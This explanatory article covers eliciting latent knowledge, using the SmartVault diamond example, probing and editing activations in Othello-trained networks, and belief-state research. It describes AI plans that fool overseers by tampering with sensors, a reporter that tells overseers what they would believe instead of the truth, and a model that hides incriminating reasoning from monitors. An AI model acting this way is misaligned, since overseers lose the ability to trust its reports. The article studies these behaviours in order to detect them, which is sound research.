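# Decoding world-state representations to find out what an AI model knows

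## The problem: learning what a model knows and its overseers cannot see

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but may not reveal in its outputs, and that its overseers cannot observe directly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem in December 2021 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make powerful AI systems act as their developers intend. Their paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), explains the problem using an imagined security system that guards a diamond, and later researchers have kept most of its vocabulary.

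*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" to mean hidden from whoever is asking the questions, whether or not the AI can observe the fact itself. In one of its examples, a drone streams its camera feed and LiDAR readings (distances measured with laser pulses) to a human operator. The operator has all the data the drone has but cannot interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone's AI may have a much better idea of how big the surrounding objects are and how far away. A model can therefore hold latent knowledge without any private source of information, if it infers more than its overseer does from the same evidence.

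### The SmartVault

The diamond sits in a building that Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. A person can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate all the machinery, so the developers train an AI system to operate it.

The system is built around a predictor, which takes what the camera has recorded so far and a sequence of actions the vault might perform, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault performs them. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose footage the second model rates highest. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but that is supposed not to matter because the person can still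 look at the outcome.

But the person sees only the footage. An action sequence that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, gets as high a rating as one that stops the thief, so nothing steers the search away from it. This can happen even if no part of the system has a motive to deceive anyone.

The obvious remedy is to add more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan and leaves people installing sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather ask the predictor about the diamond. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its computation presumably represents the tampering somewhere, since it could hardly get the footage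 right otherwise. An overseer who could get a truthful "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

They want answers only to mundane questions that a person already understands, and where anyone who knew what had happened would agree on the answer. Examples are whether the recording really comes from the camera, and whether the people in it are real or just a moving picture of people. They do not ask the AI to explain concepts that humans lack. They conjecture that this narrow version may well be enough for deploying powerful systems safely.

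### Two reporters that agree until somebody tampers

To ask the predictor anything, the developers need a reporter, a component that reads a model's internals and answers questions about the world. In the SmartVault, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation used to work out what is happening, but produces answers instead of footage. A reporter can also be much smaller, even a single weighted sum.

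The natural way to train a reporter is on scenes simple enough for a person to follow completely. A weak AI runs the vault, a person answers questions about what happens, and the reporter trains on those answers. The hope is that it will still answer honestly when the plans become too complicated for a person to follow.

Christiano and colleagues show how this could go wrong by supposing that the predictor is a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Given the values of some variables, the net yields probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net has a variable for every position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human's picture of the world is a coarser Bayes net, with a single variable for the diamond's location that takes values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of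 the country".

One way to answer "Where is the diamond?" is to translate. The reporter goes through the predictor's positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's categories those coordinates fall under, and gives that category as its answer. If s(x, y, z) is what the predictor has at a position and V is the set of positions inside the vault, the reporter says "inside the SmartVault" exactly when s(x, y, z) = diamond for some (x, y, z) in V. A reporter of this kind, which translates the model's own picture of the situation into answers, is a direct reporter. (Christiano and colleagues call it the direct translator.)

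The other way is for the reporter to predict what a person would conclude from seeing the footage and the action sequence, and to give that as its answer, without using the positions. A reporter that does this is called a human simulator.

| What happens | Where the predictor has the diamond | What the footage shows | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | On the pedestal | Diamond | In the vault | In the vault |
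| A thief takes it in plain view | In the thief's pack | Theft, then an empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A thief fixes a perfect picture in front of the lens, then takes it | In the thief's pack | Diamond | Gone | In the vault |

The training set contains only quiet nights and clumsy thefts, because those are the scenes a person can label with confidence. The two reporters give the same answers on all of them, so they get the same scores. Their answers differ only when there is a picture in front of the lens. That scene is a disagreement case, a test case in which the truth differs from what the human overseer would conclude. People wanted a reporter for exactly this kind of case.

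Training may well produce the human simulator, since people supply the labels. Friedl and colleagues have proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can rule this out with certainty, even if all the training feedback is correct. They offer no solution, but they suggest that others try several approaches, including using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, to supply some of the feedback.

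A direct reporter can also be wrong. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, saying what is true, from honesty, saying what one believes. By their definition, an answer y about a variable Y is honest if the AI's own model of the world, given everything the AI has observed, makes no other value of Y more probable. If the predictor is wrong about the diamond, an honest reporter will repeat the mistake. This complicates any attempt to grade reporters against the facts, because a wrong answer may accurately report what a mistaken model believes.

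The loop over coordinates also probably makes translation look easier than it is. In *ARC's first technical report*, the short announcement that accompanied the longer work, the Alignment Research Center identified the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will not be a tidy Bayes net, and they expect this to make an honest reporter harder to train, if anything. A real predictor may not have anything resembling a variable for what is at each position.

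### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model processes its input as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network holds a list of numbers called activations. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list using the lists for earlier tokens. The small game-playing network in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) has eight layers and 512 numbers per token at each layer, so an input of 50 tokens produces 400 lists, or 204,800 numbers. No programmer decides what any of these numbers stands for, because they result from training.

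A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which the fact is known, records the activations at some layer, trains the classifier on most of them, and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test, the activations contain information about the fact in a form the probe can use.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, only multiplies and adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer of the SmartVault predictor has just three activations. Over the training scenes with the diamond in place they average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and over the scenes with the diamond gone they average (0.1, 0.8, 0.5). One standard recipe, difference-in-means, subtracts one average from the other and uses the result as the probe's weights:

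w = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

To score a scene, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. The "in place" average scores 0.60 and the "gone" average scores −0.40, so the midpoint, 0.10, will do as a cut-off. Now a new scene comes in with activations (0.2, 0.7, 0.9). Its score is

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.9 = −0.26

which is below the cut-off, and the probe reports that the diamond is gone. Probes on real networks do the same sum over hundreds or thousands of activations. Some researchers use more flexible probes, with a small network in place of the weighted sum.

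A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers perform an intervention, which means they edit the activations during processing and check whether the output changes as the decoded fact would imply. In the example, adding w to the new scene's activations gives (1.0, 0.1, 0.9), which scores 0.74, so the probe now classifies the diamond as in place. The researcher built the edit from the probe's own weights, so the new score alone is no evidence about the predictor. The evidence comes from how the rest of the network responds to the altered activations.

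In the SmartVault, a perfect picture in front of the lens makes the footage show a diamond wherever the real one is, so even a successful edit would leave the predicted footage unchanged. That test therefore needs an output that depends on whether the diamond is still in the vault. Christiano and colleagues describe a variant in which the thief's fake screen later rips. In that case, a successful edit should change the footage predicted for after the rip from an empty pedestal to a diamond.

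Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they give informal signs of it. These include that the model's computation contains a feature robustly correlated with the fact, and that this correlation is part of the cause of the model's good performance. Probes and interventions together fit this account rather well, because a probe tests for the correlation and an intervention tests for its causal role, or at least part of it.

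Neither tool automatically distinguishes between the two reporters. In the training scenes, the diamond was in place exactly when a person watching would have said so. The weights w might therefore pick up either "the diamond is in place" or "a person would think the diamond is in place", and the arithmetic is the same in both cases. A linear probe can be a human simulator too, if the network represents what a person would think.

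### From a board to a diamond

The proposal builds on research with board games. Li and colleagues could read the position of every disc on an Othello board from inside a network trained only on lists of moves, and when they edited that position inside the network, its moves changed to match. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later showed, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that a linear probe could read the board and simple vector arithmetic could edit it. Li and colleagues hoped from the start that their techniques would become useful for models of natural language. If a probe can recover "this square holds a black disc", perhaps a probe on a far larger model can recover "the diamond is gone".

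*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes ELK in almost these terms. The aim is to find patterns in a network's activations that robustly track the true state of the world, even when nobody trusts the network's output, and to use a probe to turn those patterns into something a person can read. According to the paper, a probe that is no more accurate than the model's own answers or a human expert would still be useful if it made mistakes in different places. Christiano and colleagues mention interpretability as one way ELK might turn out to be easy in practice, although they were looking for a method that would work in the worst case.

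OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives a practical reason to want such a probe. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it is better able to control its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading that reasoning. Monitoring activations is one of the alternatives the company is investigating, according to the Financial Express in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

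Probing for a diamond is much harder than probing for a disc, though. Anyone with the list of moves can write a short program that gives the true contents of every square, and the researcher can train the probe on those answers and test it against them. The overseer has no such program for a diamond that is missing when the picture still looks perfect. Researchers have to train the probe on scenes that people understand, and people then have to decide whether to trust it on scenes they don't understand.

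## The procedure that works on a board game

Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre. A player may put a disc on an empty square only if this traps a straight run of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs. A single move can therefore change squares far from the new disc, and a square can change colour many times in one game.

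Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc. Their network, Othello-GPT, started from random weights and learned only to predict the next token. It never received the board, the disc colours or the rules. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from human championships. In new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the copy trained on random games, 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

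Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with a disc on C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest. The network still made only 0.02% illegal moves on games it had not seen, so memorization cannot explain the low error rate.

### Labelling the squares and training the probe

Li and colleagues replayed each game to label all 64 squares after every move, and paired these labels with the network's 512 activations for that move at a given layer. They trained probes on 80% of the pairs to classify each square as black, white or empty, and tested them on the other 20%. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

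Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a small hidden layer between the activations and the answer, did far better. Their error fell from 11.3% after the network's first layer to 1.7% after its seventh, while on an untrained network it never fell below 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

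### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda and colleagues used the same network but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe with the old labels.

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the same rule determines which moves are legal for each. If the network represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, it can apply that one rule on every turn. Some of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, draw on only every other move, which is consistent with the network keeping the two players' moves separate.

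A little algebra shows why black and white defeated the linear probe. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them. If it weights only m, it will predict the colour correctly on black's turns and incorrectly on white's. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the product, which is presumably what the nonlinear probes did.

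The linear probe's score fits this rather well. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would score 53% + ½ × 47%, or about 76%. Nanda and colleagues measured 75%.

The original labels described the board correctly, but in a coding that suits a person looking at it. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Othello had only two obvious codings to try. A researcher who probes a larger model for something less clearly defined and gets a poor score will find it hard to tell whether the information is missing or the labels divide it wrongly.

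The linear probe for the whole board takes in 512 numbers and gives out 64 × 3 scores, so it has 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights. Each square has three sets of 512 weights, one for each possible answer. Here is one square, D4, with invented numbers and three activations in place of 512:

| | Weights | Score for activations (−0.8, 0.3, −0.5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | (1, 0, −1) | −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.16 |
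| Yours | (−1, 0, −1) | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.77 |
| Empty | (0, 0, 2) | −1.0 | 0.08 |

The probe turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total (0.74 + 3.67 + 0.37 = 4.78). It predicts that D4 holds an opponent's disc. The second activation has no weight here because it carries information about another square.

### Whether the probe reads the board or works it out

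The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from activations that preserved only the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, raises this doubt about the original nonlinear probes.

The comparison with an untrained network doesn't fully rule out that the probe itself computes the board from the moves. The untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, and the nonlinear probe could not recover an accurate board from them. But training might arrange the moves in a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute, even if the network never computes it.

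Restricting the probe to a linear one gives a better answer, because a linear probe has little chance of working out the flips itself. Whether a square has a disc on it is a linear function of the moves, but the disc's colour generally isn't, because it depends on all the flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much this matters. Its baseline is the part of the board that can be predicted by assuming no disc ever flips, so a probe can beat it only with information about the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99, which recovered 92% of what the flips add. Most of the flip tracking must therefore happen inside Othello-GPT.

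A probe restricted to linear functions will miss anything the network stores in a nonlinear form. Control tasks let the researcher keep a stronger probe and check it. The researcher trains the same probe on the same activations, but with randomised labels. If it scores about as well on these, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about what the network stores. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, point out that this has happened on some language tasks, and argue that control tasks can themselves give biased estimates.

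Their own method is designed to measure how much of a probe's score comes from what the network learned about the world's rules. They trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each example showed the starting and final grids, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. They then probed the model at each step of the program for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

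The true rules affect the probe's score through the text that trained the language model, the labels that train the probe, and the labels that test it. Only the first effect is of interest. One could isolate it by training a second language model in a world with different rules, but that is expensive. Jin and Rinard instead keep the same model and change the labels. For example, they pretend that "turn right" means "turn left", "turn left" means "move" and "move" means "turn right", work out where the robot would have gone, and train a new probe on those answers.

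Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy when the language model learned under rules A and the probe trained and was scored under rules B. With true rules M and altered rules M′, the measurement is

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

The altered rules are a valid baseline if they are at least as easy to probe for, meaning that acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M). The second condition matters more, because it ensures that if acc(M, M) is greater than acc(M, M′), it is also greater than acc(M′, M), the score the researcher would have got by retraining the language model under the altered rules. A positive difference therefore shows that the model's own learning contributed to the probe's accuracy, however powerful the probe is.

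This correction can reverse a comparison. The training examples had shown final grids after 6 to 10 actions. For grids at that stage, the deepest probe scored about 51%, and about 15 points of that remained after the subtraction. For grids after fewer or more actions, it scored about 58%, but only about 7 points remained. The choice of altered rules also matters. When Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right, the difference was indistinguishable from noise, because the robot usually followed a mirror image of its old path and the labels hardly changed. They don't treat that as evidence against the model. A more serious limitation is that someone has to specify what the data would have looked like under different rules, which is easy for a toy robot but difficult for ordinary text.

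### Editing the board

An accurate probe does not show whether Othello-GPT uses the represented board state to choose moves. Suppose A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold the opponent's discs, and D4 holds a disc of the player about to move, so that player may play A4. If D4 held an opponent's disc instead, and no other discs made the move legal, A4 would be illegal. A researcher can make that change to the network's representation of D4 and check whether the network stops predicting A4.

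Li and colleagues made the change by gradient descent, adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They began at layer 4 and repeated the edit at each layer up to the last. A later layer can undo a single edit. In one case, they changed C4 after the fifth layer and the sixth layer changed it back, but edits at the later layers then persisted.

Nanda and colleagues needed only addition. In the invented example, adding twice the "mine" weights to the activations gives

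(−0.8, 0.3, −0.5) + 2 × (1, 0, −1) = (1.2, 0.3, −2.5)

The scores become 3.7 for mine, 1.3 for yours and −5.0 for empty, so the probe now gives a probability of 0.92 that D4 is mine. On the real network, they added such a vector at every layer. The multiplier is set by trial and error. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeats the edit in networks trained on several sets of game rules, uses 5 and acknowledges that editing all the layers at once may be excessive.

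To score an edit, the researchers take the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They add the number of illegal moves in that list to the number of legal moves missing from it, and compare the total with that of the same network left unedited.

| Edit | Source | Errors per position without the edit | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable positions | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
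| Flip a disc, unreachable positions | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector, after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Each of these tests used 1,000 positions. After an edit, each illegal move in the list of N takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about one wrong move in every 17 positions. I think the unreachable positions are the most persuasive test for ruling out memory, because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so no game in the training data could have shown which moves follow.

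In a result like this, the probe is evidence that Othello-GPT represents the contents of this square at these layers, relative to the player about to move, and the edit is evidence that the model uses this information to predict legal moves.

### When the board is there but the edit fails

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained versions of Othello-GPT with one to eight layers. The one-layer network still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing its representation of the board did not steer its moves in the expected way. Edits did steer the moves of a four-layer network. In the eight-layer network, edits to a single layer worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no visible effect, even though the probe was close to its most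 accurate there.

However, a failed edit does not prove that a network ignores the board. Li and colleagues note that after a late edit, the network has too little computation left to work out new moves. In a network with one layer, only the final output step comes after the edit. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), one layer may be enough to read a world model, but controlling it may take edits at several layers because the network builds and uses the model across many of them.

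A successful edit also does not show that the network relies only on the board to pick moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice once few squares are empty. The table shows that edits still worked at that stage, so the network seems to combine the board with some shortcuts.

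Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, traced part of how the model gets from the board to a move. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, units that respond to particular patterns. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. For 913 of the neurons in layer 5 (45%), the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's response.

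Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular square legal. Outside the middle of the board, this cut the square's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that line made the square legal, but in only 8% where a different line did. The neurons evidently do something close to what the trees describe. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and the researchers accept that they are missing other mechanisms.

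### Comparing other models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and reveal little about how a network organizes its information overall. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, each made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

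Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that carries one model's activations onto another's, instead of probing for squares. After this alignment, the activations were often very similar, with cosine similarities from about 73% to 97% on the random games (100% means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). They regard this as stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes provided.

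That seems too generous. The alignment used models trained on only 20,000 games, and with that much random-game data the same models made illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. Bart and Mistral reached the highest similarity, 97%, although each was wrong on nearly a third of its moves or more. Two models can be similar because both have learned the same board, or because both have learned the same imperfect regularities from the same lists of moves. The comparison includes no edit that could distinguish these explanations. Its main contribution is to show that success at predicting Othello moves doesn't depend on one architecture.

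### Searching for positions that break the model

All the error rates so far are averages over collections of games. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used a stricter standard. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence, and they looked for counterexamples in chess.

They trained 24 models on different sets of games and with different training goals. An adversary then played white against each model from 1,000 openings, always picking the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the models was sound. Those trained on the largest sets of games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary testing, yet the adversary forced an illegal move from 97% of the openings against a standard model trained on 10 million random games. Against a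 model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded from just under 40% of the openings, but from 86% when the games began with 30 random moves by each player instead.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained a linear probe to read the chessboard, and had another adversary pick moves that would make the probe as wrong as possible. This was a poor way to force illegal moves. In models trained on the larger sets, at most 19% of the illegal moves it did force would have been legal on the decoded board, so the decoded board could not explain most of these mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board plays no causal role in predicting moves.

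Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than their evidence against soundness. The probe read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, Hazineh and colleagues found that the board was easy to read from that layer but no longer affected the model's moves there. A chess model could use a board representation in its middle layers and still show the same pattern in the last one. To settle the matter, someone would have to edit the board representation in those middle layers, in the positions where the adversary wins.

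## What the board game does not test

Othello-GPT meets most of what one could ask of a decoded world state, because a simple probe can read the board and editing the model's representation of the board changes its moves. Neither result shows that a probe would reveal a missing diamond when the footage still looks perfect, because Othello has no comparable case in which misleading observations hide the true state.

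Let x be the evidence the overseer sees, s the true state, and h(x) what the overseer concludes from x. In the SmartVault, x is the footage and the action sequence. In Othello, x is the list of moves, and the rules supply a function f that turns any list of moves into a board:

s = f(x)

Li and colleagues considered the board a natural target for a probe partly because it is straightforward to write a program that computes f. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from 10 million chess games, relies on the same property of chess. An overseer who runs such a program always concludes f(x), so

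h(x) = f(x) = s for every x

A disagreement case requires an input for which the overseer is wrong about the board, and Othello has none. When the network also has the board right, a direct reporter, which gives the network's answer, and a human simulator, which gives the overseer's, say the same thing, so no set of such games could separate them. They can differ when the network gets a square wrong, but eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is unnecessary there because the overseer already has the right answer.

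When researchers edit the network's representation of the board so that it differs from the board the moves imply, the network's predictions follow the edited board. This shows that the network uses the representation, but it does not show whether the representation stands for the board itself or for the board as a person replaying the moves would picture it, because the same legal moves follow from either.

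### Four other conveniences

An Othello position consists of the contents of 64 squares and whose turn it is. Researchers had to work out that the model codes the pieces as "mine" and "yours", but that coding still describes the same squares. Nobody has a comparably complete list of variables for a building with a thief in it.

Correct labels are also practically unlimited, because a program can generate new games and label every square. There is no sensor to tamper with either, because the list of moves defines the game, whereas camera footage measures a room and can be wrong about it.

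The training task requires information about nearly the whole board, since almost any disc may affect whether some move is legal now or later. A network trained only to pick winning moves could ignore discs that make no difference to the best move. Similarly, training a network to predict footage encourages it to represent whatever affects the footage, but perhaps not much else.

### An illustration: the false record

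A hypothetical variant of Othello restores the gap between what the network can learn about the board and what the overseer can see. Two people play on a real board while someone else records the moves and occasionally gets one wrong. The overseer sees only this record. The network receives the record and the sound from a microphone under the board, and it learns to predict the next sounds. Tracking where the discs really are helps it do this.

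The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps and flips the disc on D5. The recorder writes E3, another legal move that would have flipped the disc on E4 instead. The record looks like an ordinary opening. The network infers from the sound that the disc landed on C5.

| Square | Really there | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
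| C5 | Black | Black | Empty |
| D5 | Black | Black | White |
| E3 | Empty | Empty | Black |
| E4 | White | White | Black |
| The other 60 | Same as the record | Correct | Correct |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 games, each stopped after the first move, the recorder makes this mistake in 20, and the network detects it in 15 of those.

| | Games | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
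| Record correct | 980 | Right | Right |
| Record false, network detects it | 15 | Right | Wrong |
| Record false, network accepts it | 5 | Wrong | Wrong |

Only 15 of the 20 disagreement cases distinguish the two reporters, and averaging accuracy over all squares would hide even those. Out of 64,000 squares, the direct reporter gets 20 wrong and the human simulator gets 80 wrong, so they score 99.97% and 99.88%. The linear probe that Nanda and colleagues trained on the real Othello-GPT was 99.6% accurate. At that rate it would make about 256 errors here, far more than the 60-error difference between the reporters. To see the difference, a researcher has to find the games with false records and score them separately.

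If the answer key comes from the record, the ranking reverses, with the human simulator marked right on all 1,000 games and the direct reporter on only 985. Christiano and colleagues point out that training will favour the human simulator as soon as the people supplying the labels make any mistakes, because the human simulator copies them.

### When the state is uncertain

The sound would seldom settle the matter completely. Suppose the recorder writes E3, and that a recorded E3 is really a C5 2% of the time. If the sound is 200 times likelier for a disc landing on C5, the odds that Black played C5 are

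(0.02 / 0.98) × 200 ≈ 4.1 to 1

or about 80%. A good network would then represent probabilities for two boards.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for probabilities of this kind in small networks in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained the networks on the output of hidden Markov models, simple machines that emit a token each time they move from one hidden state to another. An observer who knows such a machine's rules but sees only its tokens can work out how probable each hidden state is. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

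One of their machines repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. It has three hidden states, which can be named after what the machine will emit next: "zero", "one" and "random". If ηᵢ is the current probability of state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) is the chance that a machine in state i emits token x and moves to state j, the new probability of state j after seeing x is

η′ⱼ = Σᵢ ηᵢTᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢₖ ηᵢTᵢₖ(x)

The denominator just makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose all three states start at 1/3 and the first token is a 1. The "zero" state never emits a 1, so it contributes nothing. The "one" state always emits a 1 and moves to "random", so it contributes 1/3 to "random". The "random" state emits a 1 half the time and moves to "zero", so it contributes 1/6 to "zero". Dividing both contributions by their total, 1/2, gives 2/3 for "random" and 1/3 for "zero".

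| Tokens seen | Zero | One | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token after that must be 0 if the sequence so far is "1, 0, 1", but has a one-in-four chance of being 0 if the sequence so far is "1, 0". So distinguishing the two rows still helps a network that learns only to predict the next token, because they lead to different predictions later.

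Shai and colleagues trained a network with 64 activations per token on the output of a machine whose belief states form a fractal when plotted. They computed the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear map from the activations to those belief states. The map recovered the fractal, but when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point. On another machine, distances between the network's representations of belief states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). To recover the belief states on that machine, the researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers.

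They did not test whether the networks used these belief states. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested this in networks trained on two simple machines that respond to each other's outputs. They replaced the network's belief about one machine with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the one the new belief implies, although the edit worked less well for some other pairs of machines.

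Othello fits the same scheme. Shai and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that in a game with nothing hidden, the belief state is the board, with all the probability on one position.

These machines only partly reproduce the ELK problem. The hidden state is no longer a function of x, so there are disagreement cases, where the overseer's best guess is wrong. But the correct belief state is still a function of x, and anyone who knows the machine's rules can compute it, which is how the researchers labelled their data. An overseer who applies the update rule will be wrong in the same cases as a network that has learned to predict perfectly, so the two reporters will again give the same answers.

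### Larger models and ordinary text

Shai and colleagues also pointed out that any realistic board game has far more possible positions than a network has activations, so the network can't use a separate activation for each position's probability. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer. They trained networks on five independent processes whose joint belief state varies in 242 dimensions. The networks tracked each process separately, and about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations.

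Tracking each part separately loses no information when the parts are independent given the tokens, but it can lose some when they are linked. In the false-record example, D5 is black with probability 80% and E4 is black with probability 20%. Treating them as independent gives a 16% chance that both are black, but the true chance is zero because Black flipped only one of them. A probe that reads one square at a time could therefore get every probability right and still miss which squares are linked. In the 2026 experiments, networks favoured separate tracking early in training even when it made their predictions worse.

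Belief states also appear in language models not trained on such machines. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer the rules from the sequence itself. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the machine. Replacing the belief state with an unrelated one made the predictions much worse. In most cases, a separate readout trained on the activations predicted the next letter better than the language model did, so the activations held useful information that the output did not fully reflect.

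*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had one language model write text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions, and the direction changed about every 20 tokens. He then trained a smaller network on the text alone. A probe on this network identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the switching rules and the writing model's exact token probabilities. A person reading the text would probably notice nothing, so the network does seem to be tracking something its overseer would miss. But Jerpelea could train and score the probe only because he had chosen the directions and could compute the ideal observer's probabilities.

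### Games with hidden cards

Poker has players and rules, as Othello does, but part of its state is hidden. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small language model on more than two million simulated hands. A probe with a hidden layer identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 98% of the time, and a linear probe about 80%. However, the rank depends only on that player's cards and the shared ones, so it can be worked out from visible evidence, as an Othello board can. The hand's chance of winning was a better test because it had to be estimated with the other players' cards concealed. The probe's predictions of that chance had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulation, so they accounted for roughly a third of the variation. Kamel and colleagues did not edit the activations to check whether the model used this information.

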